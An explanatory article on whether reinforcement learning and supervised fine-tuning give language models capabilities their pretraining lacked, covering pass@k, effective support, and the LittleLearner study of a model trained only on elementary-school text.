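# Can reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning teach a language model what its pretraining left out?

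## The training stages and what would count as a new capability

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every item in a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words), draws one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in several rounds of training. The first and by far the largest round uses a corpus of ordinary text. Later, smaller rounds use written demonstrations and rewards for correct answers, and have brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether those gains come from new abilities that the corpus did not support or only from better use of what the corpus had already taught.

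### From corpus to finished model

In pretraining, a network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and repeats this trillions of times. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the making of six open models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. This stage used most of the computing, and the team credits it with most of the model's knowledge. The resulting model is called the base model. A model's exposure to a subject is what its pretraining corpus contained on that subject.

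Many developers then continue the same training on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text, which is called mid-training. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. Everything after that is post-training, which here means supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. Good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for them. The model writes its own answers, and an automatic checker compares the final result with the known solution or runs the code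 against tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the usual set-up, in which the checker returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, since the steps leading to the answer do not affect it. Training makes rewarded answers more probable and unrewarded ones less so. The common algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does this by sampling several complete answers to the same question, called rollouts, and comparing them with one another. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning with such checkers as the major new training stage of 2025.

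A demonstration in supervised fine-tuning can contain a fact or a step that the model would never have written by itself, whereas an outcome reward in reinforcement learning only scores text that the model has already produced.

A user can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, by adding to the prompt. Few-shot examples are solved problems placed before the new one, and an explanation prompt describes a method in words. Their effect lasts only while they remain in the prompt, but it can be strong enough to distort a measurement. Yue and colleagues left few-shot examples out when they tested base models because the examples might have altered the reasoning under study.

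In practice, the order of the stages varies and the boundaries between them blur. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and a final round of SFT afterwards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another family of fully documented models, whose mid-training included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare them for post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining and 45 billion in its post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. Given that ratio, one has to ask whether the model had already learned any skill that appears after post-training from a small part of the pretraining corpus.

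### Why ordinary models cannot settle the question

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) note in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their training data, and that most models with downloadable weights have a training corpus that is undisclosed or only partly documented. Outsiders therefore cannot check these models for contamination, meaning test problems that were already in the training text.

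Contamination can distort the study of reinforcement learning in particular. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open experiments all start from models whose pretraining or mid-training data is undisclosed. They warn that if that data included the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as real ones. The training then appears to teach mathematics when it only makes the model more likely to give answers it had already memorised.

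Publishing the corpus helps, but nobody can read trillions of tokens, and solutions circulate in many copies. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote all 164 programming test problems by hand because their model had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub. More than ten repositories there held solutions to problems from one competition site, Codeforces.

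The difficulty goes beyond copied test questions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, note that when a model shows a new behaviour after reinforcement learning, an observer usually cannot tell whether the base model lacked the behaviour, had it at a low probability, or was pretrained on data that contained it outright. They avoid this problem by using an artificial language whose rules they wrote. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, keep natural English but restrict the corpus, training a 5-billion-parameter model only on material from U.S. kindergarten to Grade 5. They can then ask whether a later intervention extends the model's abilities or only draws out latent abilities it had gained from the corpus.

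### Pass@k

Both kinds of study need to measure what a model can do at all, rather than what it does on a typical try. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. It can be much higher with many samples than with one. For example, Chen and colleagues' code model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

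Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and ask how a random selection of k out of those n would have fared. There are C(n, k) possible selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only wrong answers. Hence, for one problem,

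pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Take n = 10 answers, of which c = 2 are correct, and k = 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three answers, 56 miss both correct ones, so pass@3 = 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

The shortcut of estimating the success rate as 2/10 and computing 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.49, understates pass@k on average. This is because an estimate of p that is too low raises (1 − p)^k by more than an estimate that is too high by the same amount lowers it. The exact formula has no such bias, but according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) it requires that the n answers be independent draws from the model and that n be reasonably large relative to k. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. A higher "temperature" makes improbable tokens more frequent, and Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their smaller models, a temperature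 of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100.

On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the starting model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and no realistic chance of solving the other 40. After reinforcement learning, its chance on each of the 60 rises to 80% per attempt, but it still has no realistic chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
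|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 48% |
| 10 | 39% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |

Pass@1 has risen eightfold, but the set of solvable problems has not grown. If training had also left the model unable to solve ten of the 60 solvable problems, the trained model would score 40% at k = 1 and 50% at k = 100, and the starting model would score higher at k = 100. The average outcome reward during training is pass@1 on the training problems. A rise in pass@1 therefore confirms that the training worked, but doesn't show whether the model became more reliable on the 60 problems or learned to solve any of the other 40.

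Real models can behave like the invented pair. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pass@1 of 12% before reinforcement learning and 96% after it. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models reached 100%.

### Effective support

Asking whether the base model could have produced the answer at all is useless if taken literally, because any finite text normally has some chance of appearing. Wu and colleagues explain that the function that turns a network's output into probabilities normally gives every token a value above zero. Yue and colleagues similarly note that with an astronomically large number of samples (k), even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct solution.

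A model's effective support is the set of answers it produces often enough to find with a feasible number of samples. If each attempt is correct with probability s, the chance of at least one correct answer in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For s = 1/1000, that chance is about 6% with 64 attempts and about 64% with 1,024. If all 1,024 attempts fail, we can conclude only that s is probably below about 0.3%.

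A model may have a capability even if it solves no problems in a sample, as Qu (2026) found in *Primitives and Paths*. Qu taught a small model, Gemma-3-1B, two operations on strings of digits, then gave it 150 new problems that combined them. It solved none in 64 attempts at each problem, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 48% on average. The explanation is in the training logs, which show that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. Pass@k can also overstate a model's reasoning ability, because many attempts at a problem with few possible answers will include a lucky guess.

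### Three meanings of "new capability"

Much of the dispute is about what counts as "new". For example, if the foot of a ladder is 3 metres from a wall and its top rests 4 metres up, we can find the ladder's length by squaring both distances, adding the squares and taking the square root of 25. Each elementary operation, such as squaring or adding, is a primitive, and joining primitives into a longer solution is composition.

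A model might already write out the whole solution to a problem, but only once in 200 attempts. If training then makes it succeed nearly every time, the change is called amplification, or sharpening. It raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@k at large k.

Another model might square, add and take roots correctly when asked for one operation at a time, but never combine them into a solution in a thousand attempts. If it solves the problem after training, it has combined known skills in a way it had never seen. Pass@k then rises at large k as well, because complete solutions have entered the model's effective support.

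A third model's pretraining corpus might contain nothing about square roots, so the model fails when asked directly for the square root of 25. It has to acquire a missing primitive. Rearranging the steps it already knows will not help unless those steps can substitute for taking a square root.

Qu bases a diagnosis on the same division and calls the corresponding starting conditions amplification, composition-limited and acquisition-limited. Qu distinguishes them with two measurements taken before post-training. The first is pass@k at the largest k the compute budget allows. For the second, the experimenter tests each primitive separately by supplying the intermediate result, naming the operation to perform, and recording how often the model executes it correctly. Qu takes the lowest of these rates as the model's coverage, since one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong.

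The line between composing skills and acquiring new ones is less firm than these definitions suggest. A model that can multiply and compare might find the square root of 25 by trying 4 × 4 and then 5 × 5, in which case taking a root would be a composition of simpler skills. Qu concedes that the measured coverage depends on how one divides a solution into primitives, and that a poor score may reflect a badly designed probe. Anyone who claims that training supplied a missing skill therefore has to specify which simpler skills the model already had.

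The mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* (2025) divides generalisation differently, into exploratory, compositional and transformative classes. Its compositional class matches the second meaning above, since it tests whether a model can combine skills that it practised separately. Its transformative class requires a qualitatively new strategy. This is different from requiring a missing primitive, because a new strategy can consist entirely of familiar steps.

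### The amplification view and the creation view

According to the amplification view, reinforcement learning redistributes probability among solutions that the base model already has. The argument starts from the fact that a reward can reach only an answer the model has sampled. Any sampled answer already had some probability, which the reward can increase but did not create. Yue and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that the reasoning abilities of the trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". On this view, the base model should solve whatever its trained version solves, given enough attempts, and new patterns of reasoning have to come from outside, for instance through distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds evidence from other researchers, who found activation patterns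 linked to reasoning inside the network before any reinforcement learning. Its introduction says the field has largely settled on this explanation.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, say it is still debated whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models acquire "genuinely new skills" during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. A model that has learned the functions f and g separately can learn to compute g(f(x)), which it had not seen, and then go on to longer chains. They add that people acquire new cognitive skills in much the same way. A procedure can be new even when every operation in it is familiar, just as someone can know the moves of chess without knowing how to win an endgame. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly argue that the base model provides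 weak ingredients, which reinforcement learning builds into reliable strategies that the base model rarely or never produces within a large sampling budget. Defenders of this view can also answer the mechanical argument against it, because each update changes the distribution from which the model samples next, so a long series of small steps may lead to solutions that were out of practical reach at the start.

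The two camps are closer on primitive skills than their headline claims suggest. Yuan and colleagues require the model in their experiment to have learned f and g beforehand, and neither they nor Yue and colleagues claim that feedback that only marks answers right or wrong can teach an elementary skill from scratch. They disagree about whether the base model could have found the combined solution by sampling, and whether finding it counts as learning something new. Qu argues that the general question is ill-posed because it has no answer until one specifies what the base model can already do on the task.

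## Building a model that has seen only elementary-school material

To specify what a base model could already do, researchers need to know its corpus, and they can control what goes into it in several ways. The simplest is to set a cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. If the model can describe a later event, modern text has leaked into its corpus. Such leaks are hard to prevent. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", and that a larger model with a 1930 cut-off can name the U.S. president of 1936. A cut-off date also doesn't keep out difficult material, since mathematicians had been writing about calculus for over two centuries by 1913.

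Another option is to generate the corpus. *CurLL*, for example, provides 23.4 billion tokens of synthetic text in five stages that follow children's development from age 5 to 10. Artificial languages such as the one Abdulsalam and colleagues wrote give even tighter control, but a model trained on one never learns English. In unlearning, developers instead train a finished model further to remove a subject. This method suits the present question poorly because a model that has stopped giving certain answers may still hold the knowledge behind them. If later training brought the answers back, researchers could not tell whether the model had learned the subject or recovered knowledge it still held.

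Li and colleagues instead filtered ordinary web text by school grade. Their corpus, LittleCurriculum, contains what a U.S. pupil might meet by the end of Grade 5, at about age 11. This material is in scope (K-5), and everything above it is out of scope (Beyond-K-5). Published school standards list what pupils learn in each grade, so anyone can check whether a topic is in scope.

### Five filters

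The training data comes from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. According to The Decoder's *Research shows that high-quality education data is key to AI performance*, researchers at Hugging Face had a language model rate web articles for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to select the pages.

Li and colleagues' first filter discards a document if more than 5% of its words are ones people typically learn after age 12. Psychologists have published ratings of the age at which people learn each of some 30,000 English words. Li and colleagues compared these age-of-acquisition ratings with standard readability formulas and found the ratings separated school grades best. About 10% of the words in FineWeb-Edu have no rating, so the team estimated their ages from word frequency, since people tend to learn rare words later. The filter removed,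 for instance, an article on neurotransmitters and a cardiologist's blog post.

A document can express advanced ideas in easy words, so the team also needed labels for whole documents. They had Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash sort a sample of documents into elementary school, middle school, high school or beyond school. They based its instructions on the Common Core State Standards, which set out what many U.S. states expect pupils to learn in mathematics and English, and used software to refine the wording. Gemini labeled each document several times under different instructions, and the team used the majority label. They broke ties in favor of the higher level, because letting a high-school text through would do more damage than losing an easy one.

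Labelling all 6.95 billion documents this way would have cost about $46 million, so the team trained two cheaper classifiers to reproduce Gemini's labels. FastText relies mostly on which words occur in a document. It and the word filter both accepted about 266 million documents, which the team passed on to ModernBERT, a neural network that processes words in context and costs about 50 times as much to run. The classifiers rejected some surprisingly ordinary pages. FastText rejected one on how to find a counterfeit coin among twelve with a balance, and ModernBERT rejected a newspaper article about children who push Lego up their noses.

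The fourth filter searches for mathematical notation. Formulas are rare in web text, which left the classifiers few examples to learn from. Li and colleagues wrote search patterns for equations with letters, exponents, roots, chained inequalities, functions such as f(x), and the symbols of calculus. They discarded any document with even one match, which removed only about 0.1% of the remaining documents.

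By then the pool held roughly 100 billion tokens, more than the team needed, and they used the surplus to tighten the boundary further. For every word w that was common enough to give a stable estimate, they computed

score(w) = log₂ [ rate of w in Beyond-K-5 text / rate of w in K-5 text ],

where the rate is the number of times the word occurs divided by the total number of tokens. A word that is eight times as common in the advanced text scores 3, and a word that is equally common in both scores 0. The team put the highest-scoring words on a blocklist and preferentially dropped documents that contained them. Their reason for such caution was earlier evidence that a model can pick up a fact from very few occurrences. The planned size was 80 billion tokens, and the final corpus has 88 billion.

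### How tight the boundary is

Throughout, Li and colleagues favored precision (the share of kept documents that are K-5) over recall (the share of K-5 documents that the filter keeps). They preferred to lose suitable text rather than admit unsuitable text, because a few pages of algebra could undermine the claim that the model had never been trained on algebra, but losing one page about magnets matters little if other pages cover the topic.

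They first checked the result on CommonCoreText, a set of 460 passages with known grade levels that they took from textbooks and recommended reading. The pipeline kept 0% of the passages above Grade 5 and about 35% of those at or below it. The 0% does not rule out a small error rate. Even if all 460 passages had been above Grade 5, a filter that keeps 0.5% of such text would still have kept none of them about one time in ten. The team had also used this set to choose between word-level measures, so it was not a wholly independent test.

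Li and colleagues tested the pipeline on WeeBit, a collection of educational articles sorted by grade that they had not used to build it. The pipeline kept 2.48% of WeeBit's 6,000 passages from Grades 6 to 10, or about 150. The team inspected these and found that about half were leftover text from web scraping and about a quarter were simple stories. Only three clearly contained a concept above Grade 5: fractions, the exterior angles of polygons, and negative temperatures. Even three may be too many, because the paper elsewhere classes adding fractions as Grade 5 work.

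Finally, they searched the corpus for 126 technical phrases from the standards for Grade 6 and above, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. Because the corpus is very large, those passages contain about 80 million tokens if they are of average length. However, a passage that only mentions kinetic energy teaches little physics. The search can also miss advanced material, since a text can explain how to find an unknown number without using any of the 126 phrases.

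### The control model and the mathematics test

Any 5-billion-parameter model trained on 88 billion tokens has weaknesses, whatever its corpus. To separate these from the effect of the filter, Li and colleagues trained a control called Unfiltered, with the same size, architecture and training recipe. The name is slightly misleading, because the control also learned from educational text, though at every level. According to the LittleLearner team's model card, its corpus was 88 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu with an educational score of at least 2 and no grade filter.

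Because both models had the same number of training tokens, LittleLearner was trained far more on elementary material. The effect shows in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. On K-5 text, LittleLearner scores 0.536 and Unfiltered 0.644. The team also trained a smaller pair with 0.6 billion parameters each, for which the LittleLearner card gives 0.622 and 0.712. The small K-5 model therefore predicts elementary text better than the larger Unfiltered model, which is eight times its size.

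On passages that teachers had ranked by difficulty, LittleLearner's predictions worsened steadily as difficulty rose, while Unfiltered's changed comparatively little. On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, LittleLearner's accuracy fell abruptly outside the K-5 curriculum, while Unfiltered did about equally well inside and outside it. LittleLearner doesn't signal that a topic is unfamiliar. For example, it described Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces.

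For mathematics, the team used MathCAMPS, a set of synthetic questions that each belong to one Common Core standard, which allows comparison by grade and by skill. They first removed questions that a model with 1,024 attempts can get right without being able to solve them. They dropped every standard with fewer than 30 different correct answers, which meant mostly multiple-choice items and questions about perfect squares, cubes and their roots. They also dropped questions whose text contains the answer, because the model often just repeated the question and the automatic grader gave credit for the right number in the repetition. The model succeeded on these questions up to 23 times as often as on comparable ones.

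The final question set omits one Grade 6 standard, on equations of the form x + p = q, because the generated questions had turned into plain subtraction, such as how many of 414 grapes remain after a farmer sells 78. That is Grade 3 work, and keeping it would have inflated the out-of-scope scores. The remaining in-scope and out-of-scope questions are about equally easy to read, at grade levels 5.28 and 5.37 respectively by a common readability formula, so harder English cannot explain a lower score on the out-of-scope questions.

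### The gap before post-training

Training on the restricted corpus hurts LittleLearner's performance very little in the lower grades. Li and colleagues estimated pass@1 from 1,024 answers per question and found that the two base models scored about the same on in-scope questions. On the sequence of standards that leads through division, their scores stayed close up to Grade 6 and diverged sharply at Grade 7. But over the whole test, the gap widened gradually with difficulty, with no sudden jump at the filter's boundary.

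Despite its near parity, LittleLearner has not mastered elementary mathematics. The LittleLearner card reports an in-scope pass@1 of 31.4% and a pass@64 of 78.7% for a chat version that has already had some fine-tuning. The model can therefore solve many elementary problems that it usually gets wrong, which leaves plenty of room for amplification.

At Grade 7, LittleLearner did worse on decimal problems written as bare arithmetic than on the corresponding word problems, whereas Unfiltered did about equally well on both. The unfamiliar form of the question is evidently part of LittleLearner's difficulty, but LittleLearner also did worse than Unfiltered on the word problems.

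More attempts do not close the gap, but the paper gives conflicting figures for its size. In the main text, Li and colleagues write that LittleLearner solves fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as Unfiltered at pass@1024. In the appendix, they write that it solves about two thirds as many for the same grade and number of attempts. The text gives no underlying percentages to resolve the conflict. By either figure, LittleLearner is well behind but still solves a fair number of problems from three grades above its corpus.

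The shape of the curves is more informative. For both models, gains from extra attempts slowed by about 100 attempts and were essentially zero from there to 1,024. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of its attempts has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,024. If a test contained many such problems, the curve would climb steeply over this range. Since it stays flat, somewhat more attempts would solve few of the remaining problems.

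Li and colleagues conclude that the Grade 8 plateau is a ceiling set by the material LittleLearner has seen, and they are confident that any latent ability would have surfaced. The data support this for success rates down to about one in a thousand, but they cannot exclude rates of one in a hundred thousand. Qu's experiment with digit strings showed that reinforcement learning can succeed on a kind of problem that the model never solved in testing beforehand.

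The two models also fail on different problems once the material goes beyond elementary school. On in-scope problems, their success rates rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Beyond Grade 5, their success rates match less closely. On the out-of-scope problems that LittleLearner never solved, Unfiltered succeeded in 5.1% of attempts on average, about four times its rate on the in-scope problems that LittleLearner never solved. A 5.1% success rate is low, but high enough for correct answers to appear regularly in a modest sample. Unfiltered therefore starts post-training with correct answers to reinforce on problems where LittleLearner has produced none.

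### Model size and the splitting of numbers

A larger model might learn more from the same elementary corpus, so Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model at 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. The larger models did much better on in-scope material. At 0.6 billion, LittleLearner beat Unfiltered on this material, which the team attributes to limited capacity, because Unfiltered also had to accommodate high-school algebra and calculus. LittleLearner's advantage disappeared at the larger sizes.

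Larger versions of LittleLearner did somewhat better on Grade 6 and 7 problems, many of which still resemble elementary arithmetic. At Grade 8, size made essentially no difference, and Li and colleagues describe all three versions as being at floor. They presumably mean accuracy with few attempts, since the largest version solves many Grade 8 problems when given 1,024 attempts. The largest version is roughly eight times the size of the smallest, but it is still small by current standards. Li and colleagues caution that some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, may be weaker at this scale than in the largest language models.

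The gap might also have come from how the tokenizer split numbers. A tokenizer cuts each number into pieces before the model processes it, and may split 4127 into "412" and "7", which makes column arithmetic awkward. The team built LittleLearner's tokenizer from the K-5 corpus alone, to keep out advanced vocabulary. To test whether number splitting caused the gap, they trained pairs of 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether the tokenizer split every number into single digits.

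| Out-of-scope pass@1 (2-billion-parameter models) | Original number tokens | Single digits |
|---|---|---|
| LittleLearner | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Unfiltered | 4.6% | 10.3% |

Splitting numbers into single digits helped both models, but the control gained far more, and its lead grew from 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The original number splitting had therefore obscured part of the difference between the two corpora. The cards for the released 5-billion-parameter models also list digit-by-digit splitting, so it is unclear which tokenizer was used for the main results.

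### What the filter cannot guarantee

School grades are an imperfect guide to how difficult a skill is for a language model. LittleLearner is better at dividing by two-digit numbers, a Grade 5 skill, than by one-digit numbers, which pupils learn first. Some Grade 6 standards cover the same operations as earlier grades but require fluency or a particular method, and MathCAMPS checks only the final answer. A model can therefore score well on Grade 6 using only what was in its corpus, so a higher Grade 6 score after later training would be weak evidence that the training taught it a missing primitive. Grade 8 problems are a better test, provided one checks which operations each problem needs.

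The grade labels have errors of their own. Learning Commons offers a different language-model tool for judging the grade level of texts, and tested it on 86 texts of known level. The tool was right on 24 of 25 texts up to Grade 5 but on only 10 of 15 from Grades 6 to 8, the band just above LittleLearner's boundary. Gemini with other instructions may do better or worse, but mistakes in this band would matter most. According to the documentation for LittleLearner's *LittleCurriculum Filter*, the classifiers estimate the level of a whole document, and a single sentence gives them little information, so an advanced remark in an otherwise simple page can get through.

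Strict filtering also tended to remove longer, more complex text. On CommonCoreText, the K-5 passages that the pipeline removed had a median length of 205 words, against 115 for those it kept, and their sentences averaged 21.7 words against 13.3. LittleLearner was therefore trained on less text of this kind, whatever the subject, and some of its trouble with advanced problems could come from this rather than from missing mathematics. It nearly matches Unfiltered on elementary problems, which makes a general handicap unlikely. But those problems also tend to need fewer steps, so the comparison does not rule out a weakness that appears only in longer solutions.

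Synthetic text is the hardest leak to measure. In the final phase of pretraining, 9% of the mixture was material that Gemini Flash had rewritten for K-5 readers: 5% mathematical reasoning, 2% mathematical instructions and 2% general instructions. Li and colleagues found that neither base model could be fine-tuned into a coherent chat model without some of this data. They kept all the rewrites within the K-5 curriculum. But Gemini has learned from far more than elementary material, and a solution can use only Grade 4 words and operations while following a plan that comes from algebra.

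Luo and colleagues faced the same problem with their 1913 model. They argue that prompting a modern model to imitate historical language is not enough, because its word choices still follow modern patterns. In their fine-tuning data, every word of an answer had to come from a pre-1913 source passage or a short list of function words, with allowances for spelling and scanning errors. A comparable rule for LittleLearner would restrict vocabulary but still allow a sophisticated plan written in simple words. Such a leak would help LittleLearner, so it cannot explain why the model trails Unfiltered at Grade 8. But if LittleLearner later acquired a method that its corpus supposedly lacked, that method might already have been in Gemini's worked solutions.

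## What supervised fine-tuning can add

A worked solution from Gemini can teach a small model a method because it spells the method out, and SFT works in the same way. Given a prompt x and a demonstrated response y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training reduces the loss

L = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …],

averaged over the demonstrations, where p is the probability the model assigns. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. The steps that the model finds least likely therefore cost the most.

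Each term in the SFT loss is conditioned on the earlier tokens of the demonstration, regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose a model always starts the ladder problem by adding 3 and 4. On its own, it never reaches the step of taking the square root of 25. SFT still trains it on that step, because the demonstration supplies the correct sum of squares.

To compare this with reinforcement learning, we can imagine a model that chooses among whole answers. Each answer has an adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct answer has probability p, a small training step on the SFT loss raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, while a step that increases the average outcome reward raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). When p is one in a million, the SFT step raises the score by almost the maximum amount, a million times more than the reward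 step does. In practice, even the reward step's small increase rarely happens, because a feasible number of samples would probably contain no correct answer.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the SFT loss doesn't specify where the demonstrations come from, so what SFT can teach depends on what they contain. If none of them shows the target behaviour, the loss doesn't train the model towards it.

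A low loss also shows only that the model can reproduce the demonstrations it was trained on. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can do anything else with them, and the results differ for formats, facts and procedures.

### Format and style

The best-known argument that SFT adds little beyond format comes from *LIMA* (2023). According to its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach that format. The LIMA team collected 1,000 prompts and responses on varied subjects, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on these was enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

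The hypothesis was hard to test because terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no agreed definition. Critics found that scores on many tasks keep rising with more fine-tuning data, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these terms with a measure of task complexity in bits. The complexity of a task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ. Its complexity given a model is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with access to the model's weights. Under these definitions, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks become simple given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score against program length, and leave open how short a program has to be to count as superficial.

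No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the team built working programs, whose lengths are upper bounds on the length of the shortest one. Some add a prompt to the model, some contain a small set of extra weights, and others contain compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them. The team compressed these examples with the model's predictions, which takes about −log₂ p bits for an example of probability p. This is the SFT loss measured in bits. An example that the model might have written itself therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length, and examples add more as they become less probable under the model.

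On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte is too little to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. The critics' observation also fits the new definition, because the last few percentage points can require far more bits than the first few. With about 150 kilobytes, the same model reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

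The team then compared checkpoints from different points in training. With randomly initialised weights, the best score that any program achieved with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on GSM8K was 1.1%. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but it required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score almost no further. On this account, post-training mainly shortens the program needed for strong performance.

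Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training questions, so this gain doesn't necessarily show a new capability. The upper bounds can also be very loose. SmolLM3's score before post-training levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete copy of its weights, and a much shorter program might do as well. The main tests covered arithmetic word problems, translation into French and following instructions, all common material on the web. They give strong evidence that a little fine-tuning can bring out what pretraining taught, but they don't show what fine-tuning can do for a subject missing from the corpus.

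### New facts

Facts allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can check beforehand whether the model knows them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted question-and-answer pairs into those a model probably knew and those it probably did not. When they fine-tuned the model on an equal mix, it learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it became more likely to give false answers. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), this tendency grows with the share of new facts in the data. Other researchers have found that a newly learned answer becomes more probable in unrelated contexts.

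New facts can also displace old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals damaged what it had learned about others in pretraining, well before it had mastered the new facts. Mixing old material into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented this damage.

A model may recall a new fact perfectly and still be unable to use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested six models on facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before fine-tuning, the models could recall at most about 6% of these facts. In one example, a model learned that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets this protein, and was then asked which drug targets the proteins that embryos express. After fine-tuning, all six models recalled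 at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only about 5% to 18% of the questions that required combining two of them. In a further comparison, training all of a model's weights instead of a small added set made memorising faster, but accuracy on the two-fact questions still did not exceed 61%.

The models did much better, scoring between 77% and 98%, when they had to name something two entities had in common. But in the example Dai and colleagues give, the correct answer is already the answer to both memorised questions, so a model can succeed by repeating it.

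To find out why chaining fails, Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of an entity from one layer into another and let the computation continue. With the best choice of layers, chaining accuracy rose 2.2-fold to 6.2-fold. Copying adds no information, so the model must have stored the facts where its reasoning did not use them. The gain is an upper limit, because the team chose the layers by checking which ones produced the correct answer. They attribute the failure to the loss, which is close to zero once the model recalls a fact reliably, so training changes little else. Adding a training objective that aligned the two layers nearly doubled chaining accuracy on one model, so part of the failure comes from the ordinary SFT objective.

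*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a more favourable result from training in two phases. The model first memorises facts by rote with a special token, then learns to treat that token as a meaningful question. Deeper memorisation in the first phase led to better generalisation in the second. The evidence is only preliminary for tasks that require reasoning with the facts.

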